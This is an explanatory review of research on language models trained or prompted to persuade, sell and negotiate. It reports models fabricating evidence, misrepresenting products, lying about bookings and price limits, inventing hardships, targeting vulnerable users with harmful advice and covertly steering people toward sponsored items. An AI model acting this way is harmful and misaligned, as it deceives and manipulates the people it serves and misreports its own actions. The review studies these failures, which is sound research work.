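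The trained Qwen3-8B prosecutor went further in a forgery case that already had strong evidence, including a letter in which the defendant admitted that the documents were not genuine. Before the last round, the juror's belief was already 92%. The prosecutor still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a sworn confession that were not on the evidence list, and put the probability of guilt at "98% or higher". It could gain at most 0.08 more reward, but GRPO can strongly reinforce an attempt that scores only slightly better than others at the same case.

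After training, the prosecutor fabricated evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one. The prosecutor has more reward left to earn from the stubborn juror once the real evidence runs out. That juror's instructions may also favour fabrication directly, because an invented confession is more specific than an honest argument from circumstantial evidence. Wei and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately.

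The increase in misaligned tactics does not seem to be a general side effect of RL, because they became less common when the researchers added a penalty for them to the same reward. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern, but nobody has yet established whether it holds for much larger models.

Other researchers have trained persuaders on similar signals. In *ToMAP* (2025), the reward for each argument depends on how far it shifts the listener's attitude. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues found that a trained persuader came to rely on invented authority, much as the prosecutor relied on its forensic examiner.

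The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* instead learned to find out what was holding the listener back before trying to change it, a habit the researchers call "diagnose-then-act". That listener was told to resist pressure, whereas the jurors were told to believe the evidence. The contrast suggests that the listener's design affects which tactics a persuader learns. However, a persuader that diagnoses doubts well could still answer them with false claims.

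### Which tactics persuaded the juror?

To find out which tactics the reward favours, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. The two Qwen models played with the ordinary prompt, a prompt that allowed only a single named tactic, or a prompt that listed all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. The LLM judge then recorded which tactics appeared in each game.

Simply comparing games with and without a tactic could mislead, because a prosecutor may invent more when the real evidence is weak. In this made-up example, an invented fact always adds ten points to the juror's belief:

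| Case | Games without an invented fact | Average final belief | Games with one | Average final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 3 | 80% | 1 | 90% |
| Weak evidence | 1 | 30% | 3 | 40% |
| Both cases | 4 | 67.5% | 4 | 52.5% |

When the two cases are combined, fabrication appears to lower the juror's belief, even though it raises belief in each case. To avoid this problem, the researchers adjusted the juror's final belief and the use of each tactic for their averages in each case and in each combination of model and prompt, then calculated the correlations from what remained.

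Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's final belief. Logical appeal and anchoring (using an early piece of information as a reference point) were also positively correlated with it, so the reward did not favour only manipulative tactics.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fabrication grew so much because training can favour whichever rewarding tactics are easiest to find. Fabrication may also have had more room to grow than logic. A prosecutor presumably uses some logic in almost every game, and under GRPO a tactic that appears in every attempt gives none of them an advantage. But a prosecutor can always invent more facts.

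The correlations don't prove that each tactic changed the juror's mind. The prosecutor sees the juror's probability after each round, so it may say that guilt is 98% likely because the juror has already reached 92%. Some of the correlation for belief coercion could come from prosecutors who were already winning. The charity conversations had the opposite problem, because persuaders may have tried to make listeners feel guilty only after they had refused.

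### Was the model lying or mistaken?

Wei and colleagues call it deception if a prosecutor invents a confession but recognises that the evidence doesn't include one, and hallucination if it has lost track of what the evidence contains. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims that each model had made before training, after 50 steps and after 100 steps. They then asked the model at all three stages whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

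The model answered the question in two settings. In one, it saw the case and the evidence but was not playing the prosecutor. In the other, the judge interrupted it partway through the trial and required a truthful answer. A claim that the model made in court but rejects when asked looks like deception, while one it accepts is more likely a hallucination.

The researchers found that fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false. But when tested on the same set of fabrications, models from later in training were worse at recognising them than earlier models. Both models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than outside it.

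Wei and colleagues conclude that training weakened the models' ability to recognise fabrications. But every claim in this test was supposed to be false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would have made more mistakes without becoming any worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence. A model in the prosecutor's role might also answer "true" to keep up its own lie, which would be deception rather than hallucination.

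Some of the test items may also have been unclear. The researchers' example is about an 1804 murder trial that followed a ghost scare. The supposedly fabricated statement is that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Under their own counting rules, a statement that something is absent from the record should not count as a fabrication.

Even if training weakened recognition, that was probably not the main cause of the manipulation. Models trained to identify fabrications became nearly perfect at it but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

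### Does the behaviour spread to other tasks?

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on two of Abdulhai and colleagues' tasks, the house showing and the nutritionist's advice. Both models fabricated substantially more than before training, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. Neither model had trained on these tasks, so the increase in fabrication extended beyond the courtroom setting.

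The house-showing task is the stronger test, with 211 versions of a house whose features have fixed values. The nutrition task has only 28 versions, all based on the same five statements about topics such as protein, exercise and herbal tea. Fabrication is also harder to identify in the nutrition task, because a nutritionist who cites a real statistic that isn't in those five statements could be counted as having invented it.

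*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model that has learned to persuade starts doing so without being asked. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no outcome reward, to train Qwen2.5-7B to imitate about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics. They had first removed every argument that the dataset's creators had written to be deceptive. They then had a simulated user reject a claim and checked whether the model's first reply tried to persuade the user to accept it.

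| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining control | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial topics | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, while the fine-tuned model often argued for one. It may have learned to respond to any claim with a one-sided argument, including claims about conspiracy theories. The experiment used one small model and counted attempts to persuade, not changes of mind. It suggests that even a model trained on honest persuasion can start persuading people on harmful topics, but it doesn't show whether fabrication spreads in the same way.

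### An earlier result: training on approval

Before the courtroom experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reported manipulation by Llama-3-8B-Instruct after it was trained to get a thumbs up from simulated users, whether or not those users changed their minds. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model, then trained it to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

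The model had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways to please users. When a chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about taking "a small hit" before a critic's visit, the trained model called it a great idea. When a restaurant's reservation system failed, the model told the user it had booked the table.

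The setting closest to persuasion involves users who haven't decided what to do. In one conversation, a transplant patient is thinking about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot suggests taking a break, and the patient skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users enjoyed the harmful choice and might rate later replies more highly as a result. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and steer users towards that choice.

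### Targeting the vulnerable

Williams and colleagues then made the users more realistic by having only some of them reward harmful advice. The chatbot could see notes from earlier conversations with each user, which gave clues about who was vulnerable. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to give it to them and behave properly with everyone else.

They illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a chef who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. The two versions send the same message, but the notes describe one as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot praises the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offers to explore its causes. It tells the gullible Mateo that he "deserves only the best", blames his family and staff, and advises him to assert his dominance.

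A chatbot earns the most reward by telling vulnerable users apart from the rest, because it loses the vulnerable users' approval if it treats everyone well and the other users' approval if it gives everyone harmful advice. In further experiments with equal numbers of both groups, the model could often tell them apart from small differences in the first message, or after one more exchange.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of them. This chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxic language.

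Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

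When the researchers let the trained models reason privately before replying, they found some signs of deliberate manipulation. More often, the reasoning had become distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. Similarly, models in the courtroom experiment became worse at recognising fabrications. In both experiments, training may have changed how the models assessed a situation as well as what they told the listener.

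### Guilt, deadlines and flattery

With a belief-change reward, the manipulative tactics that clearly increased were fabrication, misrepresentation and coercive insistence. The insistence in the printed examples was fairly mild and involved no threats.

There is much less evidence on emotional pressure and false urgency. Wei and colleagues list guilt, time pressure and compliments as acceptable tactics, so an increase in any of them would not raise the count of misaligned tactics. The prosecutor also has little reason to invent a deadline in a trial about a past crime. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent trained the same way to raise funds or sell products would learn these tactics.

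Flattery emerged in Williams and colleagues' experiment, as the gullible Mateo's conversation shows, but that model was trained to get a thumbs up from users, and agreeing with them and praising them are obvious ways to do that. A model rewarded for changing beliefs gains nothing by agreeing with the listener's current view, so flattery would help only if it made the listener easier to persuade.

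### The listeners were language models

The main objection to these experiments is that the models may have learned what persuades another language model. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how well models stand in for people, using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

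The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Some errors may be due to imperfect labels, since a reply that failed at first could still have persuaded the poster later in the discussion.

The models also differed from people in which appeals persuaded them. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of people but only 24% of models, although there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and signs of credibility persuaded 57% of people and 66% of models. If the simulated juror responds in the same way, training against it would favour inventing experts and documents over appealing to guilt. That could help explain why fabrication emerged in the courtroom, but Chen and colleagues did not test the juror model or train any persuaders.

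Wei and colleagues also ran their comparisons with a DeepSeek model as the juror and found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned tactics, so the results aren't peculiar to one juror. This result is weaker evidence about people, because Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with one another considerably more than with humans.

People also update their beliefs in different ways. Cheng and colleagues describe several mathematical models of this, including one for people who move only part of the way towards what the evidence supports:

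new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief supported by the evidence

If χ is 0.5, a juror who starts at 10% and hears evidence that justifies 90% ends at 50%. This caution wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to fabricate, because it would halve the belief shift in every attempt, whether the prosecutor told the truth or lied, and GRPO would cancel out the halving when it divided by the standard deviation. Fabrication would become less rewarding only if the listener doubted false claims more than true ones.

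The jurors had little basis for doing that, because they couldn't see the evidence list. The same Qwen model identified the fabrications when it served as the judge and had the list, so the jurors were fooled at least partly because they lacked information. Many real listeners are in a similar position. A donor usually can't check a charity's accounts during a conversation, and a traveller can't see whether the booking system returned an error.

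The experiments show that an instruction to be honest, or earlier safety training, may not hold when the reward favours manipulation, but they don't measure how often a trained persuader would deceive real people, who might doubt a surveillance video from before 1913. Even if most people were sceptical, Williams and colleagues' targeting result suggests that a persuader could still learn to deceive the few who believe it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks, where models learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

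## What happens to honesty when a model is trained to sell?

El and Zou trained models to win customers, and dishonesty rose much less than in the courtroom game. In the model with the largest relative rise, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product went from 0.91% to 1.43%. They call this trade-off between competitive success and alignment "Moloch's Bargain", after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

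### Two pitches and twenty customers

The experiment used descriptions of electronics from Amazon, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each read a description, reasoned privately and wrote a one-paragraph pitch, then repeated the process to write a competing one. GPT-4o-mini played the 20 customers. Each customer read both pitches, wrote down thoughts and had to buy one of the two products. Many of the customers' biographies seem to come from films, such as those of a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto and a washed-up actor who hates being typecast.

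El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the customers. One was rejection fine-tuning on the winning pitch. The other, text feedback, which they introduced, adds a second task in which the model reads the description and both pitches and predicts what each customer thought of them:

training loss = loss on the winning pitch + sum of the losses on the 20 customers' thoughts

A loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and training reduces it. The vote shows only which pitch won, but a customer's thoughts might show why, for example that they liked a claim about battery life but not the opening line. Neither part of the formula depends on whether the pitch is true.

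After training, each model competed against its original version on the test products. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They used GPT-4o to judge which pitches misrepresented the product.

| Customers | Model | Training | Share of choices won | Misrepresentation before | After | Relative rise |
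|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% | 9% |
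| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.24% | 6% |
| Demographics | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% | 11% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% | 47% |

In the election and social-media versions of the task, the same training mostly increased populist language, unsupported figures and encouragement of unsafe acts, although it reduced unsupported figures in Llama's social-media posts.

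### Did the models sell more by deceiving?

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version gained 6.3 points in sales with a 6% rise in misrepresentation, and the other gained 5.9 points with a 14% rise. "Sales" here means the share of choices won against the original model. Every customer had to buy something, so the pitches could not increase the total number of sales.

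The relative rises look large because the starting rates are so low. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of 1,024 pitches, or from about nine pitches to about 15, which could easily be chance. El and Zou ran the judge three times and averaged the results, but its verdicts varied between runs. In two of the runs, Llama's misrepresentation rate was 2.54% both before and after text feedback. The whole 14% rise comes from the other run, in which the rate went from 1.76% to 2.73%.

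The last row of the table provides better evidence. With the demographic customers, Llama's misrepresentation rate after text feedback was higher in all three runs than the original model's rate in any run. Misrepresentation also rose in all eight rows. That would be unlikely if training had no effect, but each pair of rows shares a starting rate, so one unusually low starting rate would make both rows show a rise.

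Even if the rises are real, they explain very little of the models' success with customers. Text feedback added misrepresentation to another 0.32% of Llama's pitches for the first set of customers. If each of those pitches had won every customer instead of half of them, Llama's share of choices would have grown by 0.16 points, but it grew by 5.9. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales. Training must have improved something else about the pitches, such as their wording or which features they put first.

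This argument assumes that the judge caught most of the misrepresentation, which is uncertain. El and Zou based the judge's question on the US law against deceptive trade practices. Taken literally, the question covers only pitches that recommend, justify or play down unfair or deceptive conduct, and a pitch can contain a made-up feature without doing any of these. In a check of 20 pitches, the judge matched the human labels on 18 and missed misrepresentation in the other two.

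In one of El and Zou's examples, the product is a Garmin watch case whose description does not mention silicone. The original model wrote nothing about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials", which is vague enough to be hard to call false. After training with text feedback, it said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone. That may well be true, but the model had no evidence for it, so the claim counts as a fabrication.

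### Told to stay truthful

El and Zou instructed every seller, including the original models, to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description", so every figure in the table is for a model that had been told to be truthful. The instruction did not eliminate misrepresentation before training or prevent the small rises afterwards. El and Zou did not train any sellers without this instruction, so their results can't show how much misrepresentation it prevented.

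When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

### Do people prefer the trained pitches?

El and Zou also had people recruited online compare pitches for 49 products. Each comparison paired a pitch from the original Llama with one from the version trained on text feedback, and participants picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 925 answers from 38 people. Participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers.

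A result that lopsided would be very unlikely if people had no preference (p = 0.00016). However, the test understates the uncertainty because it treats the 925 answers as independent, even though each person gave about 24 of them and each pair of pitches received about 19. Participants also chose between descriptions without spending money.

The survey suggests that people also find the trained model's pitches more appealing, but it provides little evidence about deception. At Llama's rate of 2.60%, probably only one or two of the 49 trained pitches misrepresented the product. People could prefer the trained model's writing overall and still reject a false claim they noticed.

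### Rewarding profit

A pitch is a single message, but a salesperson can also ask questions, haggle and give up on one customer to pursue another. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model for this longer task. The seller has three similar products and three simulated buyers, each of whom will buy at most one. It can send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer. The most a buyer will pay varies from 40% to 115% of the list price, and the seller doesn't know these limits.

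The reward arrives once, at the end:

reward = profit on the items sold ÷ profit from selling every item at its list price

The formula counts any price above the list price as the list price. If the seller quotes a price below its own cost, the negotiation ends at once with a reward of −1. The seller gets the same penalty for breaking the message format, approaching a buyer who has left or offering an item that is no longer available.

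In one example, the products are three video recorders that cost the seller $55.99, $100.00 and $42.07. The trained seller gets $140, $240 and $43.99 for them, a profit of $225.93. Its reward is 0.81, the share it earned of the $277.91 profit from selling all three at list price. The untrained seller accepts an early bid on the cheapest recorder, sells the next for $100 and fails to sell the most profitable one, for a reward of 0.17. The comparison is slightly tilted toward the trained seller because its first buyer opened at $40, below cost, so it had no early bid it was allowed to accept.

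| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible list-price profit earned | 18% | 43% |
| Items sold | 66% | 65% |
| Best buyer-product pairs that the seller tried | 55% | 84% |
| Negotiations ended by a broken rule | 43% | 1% |

The seller learned to turn down low bids, hold out for prices near the list price and find out which buyer would pay most for which product. Liu and colleagues did not reward any of these habits directly. The seller earned more while selling slightly fewer items, whereas GPT-5.4 sold 78% of its items and earned only 32% of the possible profit. Rule-breaking fell sharply within the first 15 training steps because it carried a −1 penalty.

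Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty. Their six metrics cover the reward, the number of items sold, broken rules, profit and two aspects of matching buyers to products. The reward does not penalize lying, though it applies the full penalty to a quote just one cent below cost.

In the sample negotiation, the trained seller candidly tells the last buyer that its cost is $42.07, which weakens its own position. The buyer then offers $43.99. One negotiation isn't enough to tell how often the seller is truthful, but the design gives it little reason to invent product features. Each buyer's limit is fixed before the conversation starts, and a false claim about a recorder's storage is not supposed to raise it. The seller could still gain by lying about the negotiation itself. Buyers can't see one another's conversations, so it could claim to have a better offer from someone else with no risk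 of being caught.

### When researchers did measure honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a similar profit reward and checked its honesty. A buyer and a seller haggle over one item, such as a bag of rice. In each round, both name a price and send a message. They reach a deal when the buyer's bid meets or exceeds the seller's asking price, and the final price is halfway between the two. If the seller would accept as little as $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, there is $1 to gain from a deal, and a price of $1.50 splits it evenly. The seller's reward is the share of that gain it captures, or zero if there is no deal.

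During seller training, the seller knew the buyer's limit, but the buyer knew only a range containing the seller's limit. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated how truthful the seller was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness even against its own interest. The researchers trained one seller with GRPO and another with CISPO, a related RL method that Liu and colleagues also used.

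| Training | Change in price, as a share of the gap between the limits | Change in seller's honesty score | Change in share of negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | −13 points |
| CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | −28 points |

In the rice example, a price change of +0.47 would cost the buyer another 47 cents. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer who made a deal lost money. The small model playing the buyer bid more than the item was worth to it, which a person might not do.

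Honesty scores also fell when Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the sellers on goods priced at up to $10,000, and a second judge from another developer gave lower scores too. But some of the fall may reflect harder bargaining, because the judge saw the prices as well as the messages. In one printed example, a trained model's messages are nearly the same bland pleasantries as the original's, while its prices are far more aggressive.

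To find out what the messages contributed, the researchers removed them and left only the prices. The trained seller still pushed prices up but closed far fewer deals, only 2.5% in one condition. They conclude that the seller relied mainly on aggressive offers, though the messages may still have helped persuade buyers to accept them.

### Evolving emotions

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, optimised the emotions a negotiator expresses and left the language model itself unchanged. The negotiator they optimised was the buyer. Before each message, the program picks one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutrality, and adds an instruction like "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. A table of probabilities determines which emotion is likely to follow which. The program starts with 20 such tables, tests them in negotiations, keeps the best and produces new ones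 by combining and randomly altering them. It repeats this for five generations. The reward is:

reward = buyer's savings ÷ (1 + log of the number of turns)

Long and colleagues measured how much buyers saved, how often negotiations ended in agreement and how many turns they took. A failed negotiation earns nothing. They tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 in all nine buyer-seller pairings. The evolved buyers saved the most in every pairing, reached agreement nearly every time and needed fewer turns than buyers with a fixed emotion or none.

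Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through this optimisation. One seller warns, "If you cannot commit within the next 5 rounds, the price will increase." Others offer a good price only to "immediate decision-makers", or make false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

The sellers' models and strategies stayed fixed throughout the experiment, and the reward went to the buyer for getting a lower price, so the results don't show that the sellers learned to use urgency lines. Those lines came from ordinary models prompted to sell at the highest possible price. An evolved buyer might provoke more of them than an ordinary one, but Long and colleagues did not count them in either case.

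The reward could more plausibly have encouraged the buyers' own tactics. In one printed negotiation, the buyer of a $120 chandelier claims that it will have to skip meals to afford it. In another, the buyer of a used car cites medical bills. These hardships are invented, but the buyer's prompt also told it to "use emotional tactics to influence seller". Long and colleagues did not count these inventions either, so nobody can tell whether evolution made them more common.

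### Why competition could make dishonesty worse

El and Zou argue that competition pushes sellers towards deception even if none of them wants to deceive. A made-up example shows how. Two sellers offer equally good headphones to 100 customers and make $10 on each sale. If one of them invents a feature that customers can't check, ten customers switch to that seller. The table gives the first seller's profit:

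| | Rival is honest | Rival invents a feature |
|---|---|---|
| First seller is honest | $500 | $400 |
| First seller invents a feature | $600 | $500 |

The first seller makes $100 more by lying, whether or not the rival lies, and the rival faces the same choice. If both lie, each earns the same $500 as when both were honest, but every customer now hears a false claim. A seller without a rival might still gain by lying, but it would not lose the customers it already had by staying honest.

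*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) builds a similar temptation into a simulated online marketplace. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers can gain an edge only by misrepresenting quality. A seller makes $1 by honestly selling a low-quality product and $6 by passing it off as high-quality. The buyer gains $1 from the honest sale but loses $4 when deceived. Their combined gain is $2 either way, so the lie only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

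The incentive to lie reverses if enough customers can check the claim. Suppose the invented feature still attracts 10 customers but drives away 20 others who look it up. A lying seller facing an honest rival would then make $400 instead of $500. Competition can also help customers, because a rival has a reason to expose the lie. In El and Zou's simulation, customers saw only the two pitches, sellers could not answer each other, and nobody could return a product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims.

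El and Zou's experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because they didn't train a seller without a rival. During training, each model competed only against another of its own drafts. GRPO creates much the same competition for a lone persuader by scoring each attempt relative to the others. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made that competition more direct by replacing each attempt's profit with its rank among 16. The courtroom prosecutor fabricated far more than El and Zou's sellers did, although it had no opposing lawyer.

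## What do sales chatbots do to real customers?

The customers in the sales-training experiments were language models, and the people El and Zou surveyed compared pitches without buying anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they would actually receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked one in five of the books it showed readers as sponsored, without their knowledge. Some readers used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

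In three of the five versions of the experiment, researchers prompted the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books. The results show what a shop can achieve by instructing a chatbot to sell. Because none of the models was trained to sell, they don't show the effect of training with a conversion reward.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
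| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing those books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade led people to pick them nearly three times as often as they did on the search page. The five models did not differ significantly.

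The researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most people noticed none. When the chatbot was told simply to persuade, only 22.3% reported any bias, though 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real interest. But the steering may have done these readers little harm, because each catalogue search returned the five books that best matched the request and the software chose one of them at random to sponsor. The sponsored book was probably about as suitable as the other four. A shop that steered customers towards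 unpopular stock could do them more harm.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before.

### Overselling one book and underselling the rest

Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics in the chatbots' book descriptions and counted a tactic only when all three found it. The table compares sponsored books with the others in conversations where the chatbot was simply told to persuade. A difference of +96 points means the tactic appeared in almost every description of a sponsored book and almost no description of other books.

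| Tactic | Sponsored minus other books |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 points |
| Linking the book to the reader's own tastes | +65 |
| Embellishment | +43 |
| Social proof, such as citing a book's popularity | +33 |
| Outright fabrication | +3 |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 |

Outright fabrication was rare, but this label covers only claims that the catalogue contradicts, such as an inflated rating. Embellishment covers praise that the catalogue neither supports nor contradicts, such as saying that critics loved the book. Many embellishments are fabrications in the broader sense of unsupported claims. Some may still be true, because the catalogue's books came from lists of the decade's best and the models may have learned in training how critics and readers received them.

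How the chatbot treated rival books was the best predictor of what people chose. With the other tactics held fixed, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and to no sponsored book than when it treated them evenly. Flat descriptions of rivals were associated with an increase of about 19 points, and appeals to the reader's tastes with an increase of about 12. Superlatives did not predict the choice, probably because nearly every conversation contained them. The chatbots chose their own tactics during the conversation, so a reader's replies could have influenced both the tactics and the choice.

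An agent rewarded for making sales could learn to undersell the alternatives without stating anything false. For example, it could write a dull but accurate summary of a rival book. A fact-checker would pass the summary, and a penalty for fabrication would not discourage it.

### Labels and concealment

In the labelled version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and tagged each of those books "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and tags, but the difference was not significant. Given the standard errors, the effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the labelling may have helped somewhat. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the labelled version ran in a second study a few weeks after the first.

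The chatbots' tactics hardly changed. They still praised the sponsored books and hedged about the others, and they occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

People's detection score rose to only 35.1%, even though on-screen tags labelled the promotions. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the tags without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion didn't count as the hidden bias they were asked about.

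Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it harder to detect but also less persuasive. The rate at which it linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes, relative to other books, fell by half, and it almost stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. Even so, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

### Real and simulated reactions to a sales pitch

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) analysed 2,790 conversations between a company's already deployed sales chatbot and parents using its Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. Unlike Salvi and colleagues' participants, who did not pay for their books, these parents were deciding whether to spend their own money. Of the conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

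Chen used them to test whether simulated customers react like real ones. Chen stopped each conversation in a sample at up to three points and gave a language model the customer's profile and everything said so far. The model then wrote the customer's next message. Chen used a second prompt to classify the real and simulated messages into the same categories, such as resisting or deliberating. Asking about the price counted as deliberating.

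| The agent's previous message | Real customers deliberating | Simulated | Real customers resisting | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked the price. The gap after a pitch is far too large to be due to chance. The lower resistance after a push to close is less certain (p = 0.046) because it is one of a dozen comparisons.

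Suppose a trainer gives an agent one point whenever its message leaves the customer deliberating. With simulated customers, a pitch averages 0.75 points and a neutral question 0.05, a lead of about 0.70. With real customers, the lead is about 0.42. The simulation would overstate the advantage of pitching by about two thirds, so an agent trained on it would learn to pitch more often than real customers' reactions justify.

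Chen goes further and argues that pitching and pushing lose real customers, but the table doesn't show this. Real customers were much more likely to deliberate after a pitch than after a question, and only about one in eight resisted. The agent also chose when to pitch, presumably when the customer already seemed interested, so these figures don't show what effect the pitch itself had.

The type of reward may also matter. Simulated customers showed more interest than real ones, but among people who never paid, the simulated customers were no more likely to be about to buy. A reward for completed sales might therefore be less distorted than a reward for signs of progress. Both effects are predictions, because Chen measured single replies and didn't train an agent.

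Telling the simulated customers that they could be bored or impatient did not solve the problem. It made them more realistic stand-ins for people who never paid, but too resistant to stand in for people who did. These results come from one service and one author. Language models assigned the labels, and no human checked them.

### Predicting the sale after every turn

A turn-level conversion predictor estimates the chance of a sale after each message. A trainer can use each change in the estimate as a reward, just as with changes in a simulated listener's belief. If an agent admits that the product lacks a feature and the estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.40, the agent receives a reward of −0.05 for that message. A human seller can also be coached with these estimates, by seeing on screen that the last remark lowered the estimated chance of a sale.

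*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor, 2025) describes a commercial predictor of this kind, which Deepmost Innovations built to coach human sellers. Its RL training rewards accurate predictions of the outcome, not sales. GPT-4o made up the more than 1.2 million conversations it learned from, including their outcomes and the probability of a sale at every turn.

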